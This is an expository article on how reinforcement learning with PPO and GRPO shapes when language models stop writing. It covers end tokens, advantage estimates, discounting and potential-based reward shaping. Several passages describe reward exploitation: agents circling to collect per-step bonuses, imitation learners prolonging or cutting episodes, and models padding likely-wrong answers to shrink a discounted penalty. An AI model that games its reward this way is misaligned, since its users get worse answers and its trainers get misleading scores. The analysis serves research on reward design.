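# Premature stopping and length exploitation in reinforcement learning of language models

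## How does a language model learn when to stop?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Training changes the length of the answers as well as their content. Premature stopping is a failure in which the model ends its text before solving the problem. Length exploitation is the wider group of failures in which training makes answers shorter or longer because that earns more reward, not because it improves them. Both failures depend on the choice the model makes at every point in the text, whether to continue or stop.

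A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling program draws one. The vocabulary includes an end token, often written EOS for "end of sequence", and the answer ends when the program draws it. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) explains that researchers introduced this token because a model that assigns probabilities to whole texts needs a way to end them, or the probabilities do not add up to one.

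Many models have more than one such token. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, list those of several model families. The Qwen3 base models, for instance, stop only on a marker for the end of a document, while their post-trained versions also stop on a marker that closes a turn of chat. The probability of stopping is then a sum over the set $\mathcal{E}$ of end tokens, given the text so far, $s$:

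$$\pi(\text{STOP}\mid s)=\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\pi(e\mid s)$$

In what follows "the end token" means whatever closes the answer, and its probability means this sum.

Before reinforcement learning begins, a model has already learned something about when to stop by predicting the next token, including the end token, in existing text. It may give the end token too much probability, which cuts text off early, or too little, which lets it continue after it has covered everything relevant. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) collects cases of both. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the later training into instruction tuning on example answers, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The textbook also includes an example of how much this later training affects stopping. Given the words "The president of the united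 states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with loosely related text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning developed around agents that act step by step, such as simulated robots and game players. Researchers describe text generation in the same terms, as set out in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). The state is the prompt together with every token written so far, and the action is the next token. Each new token is added to the end of the text, so the only randomness is in sampling the token. The policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability, is the language model. An episode is one complete answer.

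Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model has written "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68". That text is the state. The available actions include "so", "340", many tokens that would make no sense here, and the end token.

The end token is an action like any other in that the same network computes its probability and the same training step changes it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the action that moves the process into an absorbing state, where nothing further happens and no more reward can be earned. The model therefore can't repair a premature end token in the next sentence, as it could a clumsy word, and the token also fixes the text that will be scored. In a game or a robot task, the environment usually determines when the episode ends, whereas in language generation the policy determines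 the episode's length, as the survey by Yang and colleagues points out. Any update that shifts token probabilities can therefore change how long the episodes are.

### Reward, return and advantage

For mathematics, the reward usually comes from a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with the known one. This reward is terminal, meaning that it is given only once, at the end. In the example, every token of working gets 0, and the end token gets 1 if the answer is 408 and 0 otherwise. Some set-ups give −1 for a wrong answer instead of 0.

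The return is the total reward from a given point onwards. If the answer has $T$ tokens, the last of them the end token, and $r_t$ is the reward for token $t$, the return from token $t$ is

$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{T-t}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}$$

so that, with a reward only at the end, a right answer to the multiplication has a return of $\gamma^{T-t}$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. With $\gamma=0.99$, the 1 that waits for "408" a hundred tokens ahead counts as 0.37. With $\gamma=1$ it counts as 1 at any distance, and nearly all training frameworks for language models use that setting; a lower one makes a right answer worth less the longer it runs. When $\gamma=1$ and the verifier pays 1 or 0, the expected return is simply the probability of a right answer, as Ayoub and colleagues note.

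The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the average return the policy gets from that state onward. If the model reaches the correct answer, 408, nine times in ten after writing "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68", that state has a value of 0.9. The advantage of a token is the average return after writing it minus the value of the state before it. If the next token begins the subtraction "340 − 68", from which the model recovers one time in ten, its advantage is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) state in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the training step pushes an action's probability up if its advantage is positive and not otherwise.

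The amount subtracted is the baseline. It helps distinguish a high reward due to a good answer from one due to an easy question. A correct answer of 408 gets a reward of 1 whichever model produces it, but subtracting a baseline of 0.9 leaves 0.1, while subtracting a baseline of 0.2 leaves 0.8.

These definitions give an exact condition for stopping. Let $p$ be the current probability of the end token, $R$ the reward the text would earn if it ended now, and $C$ the average return from going on. The value of the state is $pR+(1-p)C$, and subtracting it from $R$ gives

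$$A(\text{STOP})=(1-p)(R-C)$$

Stopping has a positive advantage exactly when the reward for the current text, $R$, is higher than the expected reward if the policy continues, $C$. Before the model has written the correct answer, 408, $R$ is 0 and $C$ is high, so the advantage of stopping is negative. After it writes 408, $R$ is 1 and $C$ is either 1 or slightly lower, depending on how often the model goes on to replace the right answer with a wrong one. The advantage of stopping is then small or zero, so training encourages stopping only weakly or not at all.

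A training algorithm never has these exact quantities, so it estimates advantages from a limited number of sampled answers. Some algorithms also use a value model, a second network that predicts the return still to come from a partial answer. For the half-finished multiplication above, a good value model would output about 0.9.

The KL penalty also affects length. It penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In its common form, the penalty on each token is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give that token. Suppose the reference gives the end token a probability of 0.1 after "17 × 20 = 340", the policy has drifted to 0.4, and $\beta$ is 0.04. The penalty for stopping there is about 0.055, which is small compared with a reward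 of 1. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that work on reasoning tasks often uses a tiny $\beta$ or drops the penalty.

Truncation means cutting off an answer at a maximum length before the model has produced an end token. With a limit of 30 tokens, an answer that calculates 17 × 24 by adding 24 seventeen times is cut off mid-sum, so the verifier doesn't find the correct result, 408.

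### One PPO update

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. Applied to a language model, one round goes like this:

1. The current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. The program records the probability each token had when the model wrote it.
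2. The verifier scores each answer. The program puts that score on the last token and subtracts the KL cost from the reward of every token.
3. The value model predicts $V(s_t)$ at every position.
4. The program computes an advantage for every token from the rewards and the predictions.
5. The optimiser takes several gradient steps that raise the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lower the probability of tokens with negative advantage, within limits.
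6. The value model trains on the same answers, to bring its predictions closer to the returns. The updated policy then writes the next batch.

The fourth step normally uses generalized advantage estimation, or GAE. It starts from the surprise at each token, the amount by which the prediction moved once the token was there:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

After the end token there is nothing left to earn, so the value there is 0. The advantage of a token is a weighted sum of its own surprise and all the later ones:

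$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The setting $\lambda$, from 0 to 1, controls how much a late reward affects the credit given to earlier tokens. Suppose the value model predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 before the last three tokens of a right answer, the reward is 1, $\gamma=1$ and there is no KL penalty. The surprises are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. With $\lambda=1$, the first of the three tokens gets a credit of 0.5, which is the reward minus the prediction made before that token. With $\lambda=0$ it gets only its own surprise of 0.1, and with the usual 0.95 it gets 0.47.

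"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" (Schulman et al.) describes the choice of $\lambda$ as a tradeoff between bias and variance. At $\lambda=1$, a faulty value model does not bias the gradient, but the estimates are noisy because they depend on everything that happens later in the answer. Lower values reduce the noise but rely more on the value model's predictions, so its errors enter the advantages.

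The "limits" in the fifth step are what gives PPO its name. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's new probability divided by its recorded one. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. If the end token had a probability of 0.5 when the model wrote it and its advantage is positive, this term stops pushing once the probability reaches 0.6. If the advantage is negative, it stops at 0.4. The clipping limits how far the end token can profitably move in one round. It does nothing to prevent a steady drift over hundreds of rounds.

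### One GRPO update

The value model takes a lot of memory and compute, since it is often about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well when only the last token of an answer carries a reward. For these reasons, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value model.

The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. A scorer, in that work a trained reward model, in later work often a verifier, gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The program then subtracts the group's mean reward, $\mu$, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$, and every token $t$ of answer $i$ receives the result as its advantage:

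$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If one answer in a group of four gives the correct result, 408, and the others do not, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token of the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and each token of the wrong ones gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the question provides no reward signal in that round. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes. The optimiser then uses the same clipped objective as PPO, averaged first over the tokens of each answer and then over the group. The KL penalty goes directly into this objective instead of into the rewards, so it does not affect the advantages.

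In practice, PPO uses a separate baseline for each position in the text, while GRPO uses one for the whole question. GRPO therefore assigns the same negative number to the mistake "340 + 68 = 418" and to the correct steps before it.

### What the updates do to the end token

Both PPO and GRPO make stopping at the point where an answer ended more likely if the answer was right and less likely if it was wrong. In PPO, ignoring the KL penalty, the end token's advantage is the reward minus the value model's last prediction. If that prediction was 0.7, the end token's advantage is +0.3 for a right answer and −0.7 for a wrong one. In GRPO, the end token gets the same advantage as its whole answer, which is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one whenever the group contains both.

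The other positions matter too, because the end token was available at every one of them. Probabilities at a position must add up to 1, so a change to the token the model wrote changes all those it did not write. Zhu and colleagues work out the effect on the logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. Up to a factor common to all the tokens at one position, a written token $y$ with advantage $A$ changes the logits by

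$$\Delta z_y= A\,(1-p_y),\qquad \Delta z_v=-A\,p_v\ \text{ for every other token } v$$

where $p$ is the probability before the update. Suppose the text so far reads "340 + 68 = 418", and the policy gives the end token 0.6, "Check" 0.3, and everything else 0.1. If the model stops there and the algorithm assigns an advantage of −1, the end token's logit changes by −0.4 and that of "Check" by +0.3. This is the correction one would want. Now suppose the model writes "Check", bungles the check, and ends with a wrong answer anyway. With the same advantage of −1 on "Check", its logit changes by −0.7 and the end token's by +0.6. The failure has taught the model to stop at 418.

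Training on a wrong answer therefore makes the model less likely to stop where it did, and can make it more likely to stop at plausible stopping points it passed. Training on a right answer makes stopping more likely at the end and less likely everywhere before it. The size of the change at those earlier points depends on the end token's probability there. In the middle of a sum, both are close to zero. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same rule and stresses that, when the written token was not the most likely one, the largest increase goes to the token that was. Suppose the model wrote a token with probability 0.1 when another token had probability 0.8 and the end token had 0.1. A negative advantage then raises the end token's logit slightly, but its probability falls because the logit of the most likely token rises much more.

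In PPO, advantages vary from token to token within an answer. Even a wrong answer can contain tokens with positive advantage, such as a correct first step that raised the value model's prediction, and training makes the end token less likely at those positions. In GRPO with a terminal reward, the advantage has the same sign at every token in an answer. With both methods, the network shares its parameters across positions and problems, so training on one question also affects when the model stops on similar questions.

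### Two failures and three kinds of pressure

A model that stops too soon might answer 17 × 24 with "17 × 20 is 340, so the answer is about 400", although a few more tokens would have brought it to 408. Length collapse is when answers shorten rapidly during training and accuracy falls with them or soon after. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern for PPO on long mathematical reasoning. Yang and colleagues, in their work on end tokens, illustrate the opposite failure with a Qwen3 model that reaches the correct answer early and then repeats itself until it has used up its token budget.

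Both failures concern when a model ends its own text. They are unrelated to "early stopping" in the usual machine-learning sense, where a person or script halts a training run before its scheduled end, typically because performance on held-out data has stopped improving.

Pressure on length can come from the length limit, from the way the algorithm estimates advantages, or from the reward itself. The limit creates pressure because a truncated answer often contains no final result and so is marked wrong. Some systems also penalise truncation directly. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes the "EOS trick", used in training summarisers, which gives any summary without an end token a fixed score of −1, whatever its content. This gives the model a reason to finish within the limit that doesn't depend on the quality of the summary.

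Advantage estimates can favour a particular length even when the verifier checks only the final answer. This bias is harder to detect because it doesn't appear in the reward function. In PPO, if the value model's errors depend on position in the text, those errors carry over to the advantages. In GRPO, some of the averaging and dividing described above can tilt updates towards longer answers.

The reward can also directly favor longer or shorter responses. A designer may subtract points for each token or choose a discount factor below 1, and a learned scorer may give higher scores to longer or shorter text. Even a plain verifier affects length, in a way that depends on the reward it gives for a wrong answer and for no answer.

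## When does the reward make stopping early, or never stopping, the best choice?

Suppose training always found the policy with the highest expected return. Any fault in the length of the answers would then come from the reward and the discount factor, and a designer could find it by arithmetic before training. The end token is still the better choice when the reward for stopping now, $R$, is greater than the policy's expected return from continuing, $C$. Both are easy to calculate for the common kinds of reward.

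### A cost or a bonus for every token

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no discount, and each token carries a penalty of 0.001. A 200-token answer that is right 60% of the time has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A 1,000-token answer that is right 80% of the time has an expected reward of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The two would tie at a penalty of 0.00025 per token, because the longer answer uses 800 more tokens to gain 0.2 in accuracy.

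This reward causes problems on hard questions, even for a designer who wants short answers. If 200 tokens of work give only a 10% chance of success, the expected reward is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, while stopping immediately earns about 0. The best policy therefore writes the end token immediately on every question that is hard enough. If it can never solve a question, any length penalty, however small, makes stopping immediately the best choice.

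If the cost is replaced by a bonus of 0.001 per token, a model that already has the right answer earns 1 by ending and 1.001 by writing one more token and then ending. The same is true after each additional token, so the best policy is to continue until the length limit. Discounting weakens this incentive. With a discount factor $\gamma$, writing one more token and then ending is worth $b+\gamma R$, where $b$ is the bonus and $R$ is the reward for the answer, so continuing is better only if $b>(1-\gamma)R$. At $\gamma=0.99$, a model with the right answer no longer gains by continuing if the bonus is below 0.01. If its answer is wrong, $R=0$ and any bonus still makes continuing better.

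In a game that always lasts 100 steps, adding a constant to the reward for each step adds the same total to every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. In text generation, the policy chooses the number of steps, so adding a positive constant rewards longer responses.

In the best-known case of such a reward, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles "with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The slides reduce the problem to a row of positions where every move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for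 each move towards the goal makes a forward step worth +2, while a backward step is still worth −1. Each trip forward and back therefore gives +1, so without a time limit the agent can collect more reward by repeating such trips than by reaching the goal. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes a similar case from a boat-racing game, where the agent circled a small area to collect the same items repeatedly and never finished the race.

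Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found both failures in imitation learning, where the reward was not meant to favor any episode length. In the method they studied, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a move came from an expert rather than the learner. The learner receives a reward at each step, calculated from $D$. One common formula, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, and another, $\log D$, is never positive. Once the episode is over, the reward is 0 by convention. The first formula therefore gives the learner a reason to prolong the episode, while the second gives it a reason to stop early.

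Their worked example has two places and a goal. The expert goes from place 1 to place 2 and on to the goal. A learner could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Against such a learner, a fully trained discriminator gives the move from 1 to 2 a $D$ of 1/2, since that move makes up half of the moves on both routes. It gives the last move a $D$ of 2/3. With the never-negative formula and base-10 logarithms, these moves earn rewards of 0.30 and 0.48, and the step back, which the expert never takes, earns about 0. At $\gamma=0.99$ the expert's route is worth 0.77 and the detour 1.06, so the learner earns more by turning back than by copying the expert.

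Kostrikov and colleagues tested this effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose true reward includes a bonus for staying upright. They replaced the discriminator with a constant 0.5, so the learner saw no demonstrations and received the same positive reward for every step. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because surviving was most of what it needed to learn. On two robot-arm tasks, where the aim was to reach or push a block quickly, the never-negative formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. A third formula, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, can give positive or negative rewards, but they are mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the learner from the expert. Agents then often learned to finish the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

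Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by having the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after the end, instead of assuming that it is worth 0. The reward for ending then depends on whether the expert would have ended there. With this change, the arm quickly learned both tasks. A language model's end token is also assumed to be worth 0, so a scorer that gives only positive scores to the steps of a solution favours more steps, and one that gives only negative scores favours fewer.

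The KL penalty can also act as a per-token penalty. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train a model of 1.5 billion parameters on four olympiad problems. The model never solved any of them, so all the advantages were zero and only the KL penalty was left. The answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The authors think this happened because short answers incur a smaller KL penalty. That cannot be the whole explanation, since a policy identical to the reference model incurs no penalty at any length. Shorter answers may reduce the penalty once the policy has drifted from the reference model, but the penalty alone does not make them the best choice.

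### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Designers add rewards for intermediate steps because a single reward at the end gives little guidance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

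$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, the places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward earns the bonus of 3 as before, but a move back now loses 3. A trip forward and back totals +2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus. In general, when rewards are undiscounted, the shaping rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based rewards never change the optimal policy, and that any other added reward changes it in some environments.

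In the proof, let $Q(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Shaping changes this return to $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. It subtracts the same amount for every action available in a state, so the order of the actions stays the same. This identity holds for every policy, not only the best one, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

The end of the episode needs separate treatment, which Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, supplied. Adding up the shaping rewards over an episode of $N$ steps cancels every potential in the middle and leaves

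$$U_\Phi=U+\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

where $U$ is the original return and $U_\Phi$ the shaped one. The potential of the starting state, $\Phi(s_0)$, is the same whatever the agent does. The potential of the last state is not, because the agent's actions determine where and when the episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first earns $1000\gamma$ and entering the second $100+10\gamma$, so for any $\gamma$ above 10/99 the agent prefers the worthless ending. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops removes the problem. Grześ had earlier proposed paying no shaping reward on the last step, but this fails, because the potential of the state before the last one then distorts the choice in the same way.

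In the theory with a discount, the agent stays in the final state forever and receives $(\gamma-1)\Phi$ at every step. The discounted sum of these rewards is exactly $-\Phi$, which cancels the leftover term. A training program needs the correction because it stops at the end of the episode and never adds these rewards. Without a discount, the later rewards are all zero, and the theorem as Klassen presents it already requires a potential of zero in the final state.

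For a language model this matters in every answer, since each finished text is a different final state. Suppose a designer uses a scorer's rating of the text so far as the potential, with no discount. The rating is 0.9 for the 200-token answer that is right 60% of the time, and 0.6 for the 1,000-token answer that is right 80% of the time. If the finished texts keep these potentials, the short answer is worth 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 and the long one 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, each less the same starting potential. If the final potential is zero instead, they are worth 0.6 and 0.8 less that amount, so the long answer correctly ranks higher. With a discount, even a scorer that gives every finished text a potential of 1 favours shorter answers, because at $\gamma=0.999$ the leftover term is 0.82 after 200 tokens and 0.37 after 1,000. Grześ's rule also covers episodes that a step limit cuts off, so a truncated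 answer needs a final potential of zero too.

The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, but not that training will reach one, or reach it faster. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several algorithms that learn $Q$ directly, shaping leads to the same updates as starting from different initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the benefit of shaping depends on those initial estimates and on the rewards from the environment. In GRPO without a discount, correct shaping has no effect if the program adds up each answer's rewards before comparing the group. Shaping then lowers the total reward of every answer to a prompt by the same $\Phi(s_0)$, and subtracting the group's mean removes this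 shift.

### One reward at the end, with a discount

With a discount factor below 1, a designer can leave the intermediate tokens without any reward and still favour short answers. If an answer takes $T$ tokens and is right with probability $p$, its expected return at the first token is $p\,\gamma^{T-1}$. For the two answers from before, the results are:

| Discount factor | 200 tokens, 60% right | 1,000 tokens, 80% right |
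|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 0.9999 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Stopping early and continuing have equal expected discounted reward when $\gamma^{800}=0.6/0.8$, or at about $\gamma=0.99964$. A difference in the fourth decimal place of $\gamma$ can therefore determine whether the best policy stops early or continues to a more accurate answer.

A discount acts like a probability of $1-\gamma$, after each token, that the answer is cut off and gets no reward. At $\gamma=0.999$, an answer has an even chance of reaching about 690 tokens without being cut off, and at 0.9999, about 6,900. The effect depends on the answer's length multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so a discount that suits one task can be severe for another. At 0.9999, a 20,000-token answer that is right 80% of the time has an expected discounted reward of only 0.11, while a 2,000-token answer that is right 60% of the time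 has one of 0.49.

The same arithmetic applies to each decision to continue. Suppose a model has finished 17 × 24 with a 95% chance of being right, and a 30-token check would raise that to 97%, a factor of 1.021. At $\gamma=0.999$, the check would have to raise the chance by a factor of 1.030 to offset the discount from the extra tokens, so the best policy skips it. At $\gamma=0.9999$, the required factor is only 1.003, so the best policy checks.

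On a question the model cannot answer correctly, a discounted reward of 0 or 1 favors neither stopping nor continuing, because every answer earns 0, whereas a penalty per token favors stopping immediately. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success after 200 tokens, it is worth about 0.08 at $\gamma=0.999$, which is better than giving up. With a penalty of 0.001 per token instead of discounting, the same attempt is worth −0.1, so giving up is better.

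### When a wrong answer costs a point

Without a discount, scoring a wrong answer −1 instead of 0 doesn't change which policy is best, as long as every answer is marked right or wrong, because it only rescales and shifts the expected reward. With a discount, it can reverse the preference for short answers. The expected return becomes $\gamma^{T-1}(2p-1)$, which is negative when the answer is more likely wrong than right, and discounting then brings the return closer to zero as the answer gets longer.

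At $\gamma=0.999$, the expected returns are:

| Chance of being right | Score for a wrong answer | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.015 |
| 80% | −1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.011 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| 20% | −1 | −0.54 | −0.22 | −0.011 |

In the last row, 3,900 tokens of padding improve the expected return from −0.54 to about −0.01 without making the answer any better. The same discount factor therefore shortens answers to questions the model can probably solve and lengthens answers to those it probably can't. If a wrong answer earns 0 instead of a penalty, no row improves with length, so a discount never favours delay for its own sake. If we picture the discount as a program that breaks off answers at random, padding gives the program more chances to cut the answer off before the verifier imposes the penalty.

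The turning point depends on the size of the penalty. If a wrong answer scores $-w$, the expected reward is negative when $p$ is below $w/(1+w)$, which is one half for a penalty of 1 and one third for a penalty of 0.5. In their PPO experiments, Fatemi and colleagues used a penalty of 0.5 for a wrong answer and 1 for giving no answer in the required box. If we combine those scores with a discount of 0.999 and a limit of 4,000 tokens, an answer after 100 tokens with a 20% chance of being right is worth −0.18. Writing to the limit without answering is worth −0.02, although its penalty is twice as large.

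Without a discount, whether the best policy stops to answer depends on the score for giving no answer. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and a truncated response 0, the best policy answers only when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and otherwise continues until it reaches the length limit. If a wrong answer instead scores 0 and a truncated response −1, the best policy always answers, however poor its guess.

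Fatemi and colleagues argue that negative rewards lengthen answers even at $\gamma=1$, by a different route. They analyse the PPO loss, averaged over the tokens of an answer, for a GAE $\lambda$ below 1. If the value model's predictions change little from token to token, and the reward minus its last prediction is $R'$, with the same sign as the reward, the average loss is roughly proportional to

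$$-\frac{R'}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

With $\lambda=0.95$ and $R'=-0.5$, the loss is 0.1 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.01 for one of 1,000. They conclude that PPO favours longer answers when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems that it always got wrong, with a constant reward of −0.5. The loss fell as the answers grew longer.

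This argument is about the training algorithm, not the best policy. With a constant reward of −0.5 and no discount, every length has the same return, so no length is better than another. The experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula predicts a smaller loss for longer answers whatever made them long. The two curves would therefore move together even if something else made the answers longer.

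### Accuracy first, then shortness

The worked examples might suggest that a discount always trades accuracy for brevity. Ayoub and colleagues proved that under certain conditions it doesn't have to. They assume a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, paid at the end, and a maximum length $H$. For a policy $\pi$, let $p(\pi)$ be the probability of a right answer and $L(\pi)$ the average length of its right answers. With $\varepsilon=1-\gamma$, the discounted objective is

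$$J_\gamma(\pi)=p(\pi)\big(1-\varepsilon\,(L(\pi)-1)\big)+\text{remainder},\qquad |\text{remainder}|\le \tfrac12(H-1)(H-2)\,\varepsilon^2$$

Length enters only through a term multiplied by $\varepsilon$, which approaches 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the limit, accuracy therefore comes first, and length matters only between equally accurate policies.

To make this exact, they use a concept that the mathematician David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best policy for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. They prove that every Blackwell optimal policy has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest right answers. The proof is by contradiction. If another policy were more accurate, its advantage in the first term would outweigh everything else once $\gamma$ was close enough to 1, so the Blackwell optimal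 policy would not be the best there. If another policy were equally accurate but had shorter right answers, the first terms would cancel and the second term would make the shorter policy better.

Their illustration has three policies. One stops after two steps and is right with probability $p$. The other two are always right, but one is slower on average. If $p$ is 0.8 and the accurate policies average 3.2 and 3.5 steps, any discounting favors the faster of the two, which is the harmless effect a designer wants. Below a discount factor of about 0.83, however, the two-step policy has a higher value than both. At 0.8 it is worth 0.64, compared with 0.61 for the faster accurate policy, and at 0.9 it is worth 0.72, compared with 0.79. In the earlier choice between 200 and 1,000 tokens, the corresponding threshold is 0.99964.

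Ayoub and colleagues also state that a small negative reward for each step is equivalent to discounting in this setting, citing a textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas. But the expansion shows that, to first order, discounting subtracts $\varepsilon$ per token only from the reward for right answers, while an ordinary token penalty also applies to wrong answers. If either penalty is small enough, accuracy comes first. Ties are then broken differently, because discounting favors the shortest right answers and the token penalty favors the shortest answers overall. When the penalty is larger, the two can favor different choices about whether to attempt a hard question at all, as in the case with a 10% chance of success.

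The theorem depends on the 0/1 reward. Repeating the expansion with −1 for a wrong answer gives

$$J_\gamma(\pi)\approx 2p-1-\varepsilon\big(p\,(L_{\text{right}}-1)-(1-p)(L_{\text{wrong}}-1)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{right}}$ and $L_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average lengths of right and wrong answers. Accuracy still comes first for $\gamma$ near 1. After that, the best policy shortens its right answers and lengthens its wrong ones.

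The longer the answers, the closer $\gamma$ must be to 1 for the expansion to be accurate. For $H=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.9999$, the remainder is at most 0.005, and the expansion gives 0.72 for the long answer in the running example, which matches the exact value to two decimals. At $\gamma=0.999$, the remainder can be as large as 0.5, and the expansion gives almost 0, while the exact value is 0.29. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, keeping the remainder below 0.1 requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.999986.

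Ayoub and colleagues derive a general bound on the threshold, but it is too loose to use for choosing a discount factor. For a problem with ten states, 0/1 rewards and no randomness outside the policy, it guarantees only that the threshold is below $1-10^{-154}$. Real problems have vastly more states, because the state of a language model is the whole text so far. The threshold also differs from question to question, and a single discount factor for a whole training set has to be high enough for the most demanding question. In practice, Ayoub and colleagues search for a value by trial, lowering $\gamma$ until training accuracy begins to suffer.

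Ayoub and colleagues' proof that a Blackwell optimal policy exists assumes a finite set of possible policies. Each policy's return is a polynomial in $\gamma$, so any two policies that differ in return can tie at only finitely many discount factors, and above the last tie the ranking is fixed. This argument fails for a neural network with adjustable probabilities, which has a continuum of possible policies, and a Blackwell optimal policy may or may not exist there. For example, in a family of policies where saving $100x$ tokens lowers accuracy from 1 to $1-x^2$, the accuracy loss is tiny compared with the saving when $x$ is small. The best policy therefore gives up a little accuracy at every $\gamma$ below 1, and no single policy is best for all $\gamma$ near 1. Ayoub and colleagues avoid this problem by considering the model as they deploy it, always choosing its most likely token, which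 leaves a finite number of policies. But training still adjusts the probabilities of the sampling policy, and the best sampling policy may not give the best deterministic one.

Even when long answers are the best policy, training may not reach it. In the condition for stopping, $C$ is what the current policy earns by continuing, not what a better one could earn. Suppose that at the start of training the model is right 60% of the time after 200 tokens and only 62% after 1,000, because it hasn't yet learned to use the extra tokens. At $\gamma=0.9999$ the short answer is then worth 0.59 and the long one 0.56. Training moves the policy towards short answers, so the model gets less practice at the long ones, which could have reached 80% accuracy and been worth 0.72. Preventing this at the start would require $\gamma$ above about 0.99996, although 0.99964 is enough once the model has learned to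 use the extra tokens. Ayoub and colleagues warn that a policy that changes too fast under a discount learns to stop early and "forgets how to reason". They slow the change by adding a KL penalty towards a regularly refreshed reference model.

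## What happened when researchers changed the discount factor?

Nearly all training frameworks leave the discount factor $\gamma$ at 1, and Yang and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that researchers rarely explore other values. Answers have a finite length, so designers don't need a discount to keep the return finite. Yang and colleagues list a lower $\gamma$ as a largely unexplored way to control length, and suggest studying how it would interact with the length penalties that designers already use.

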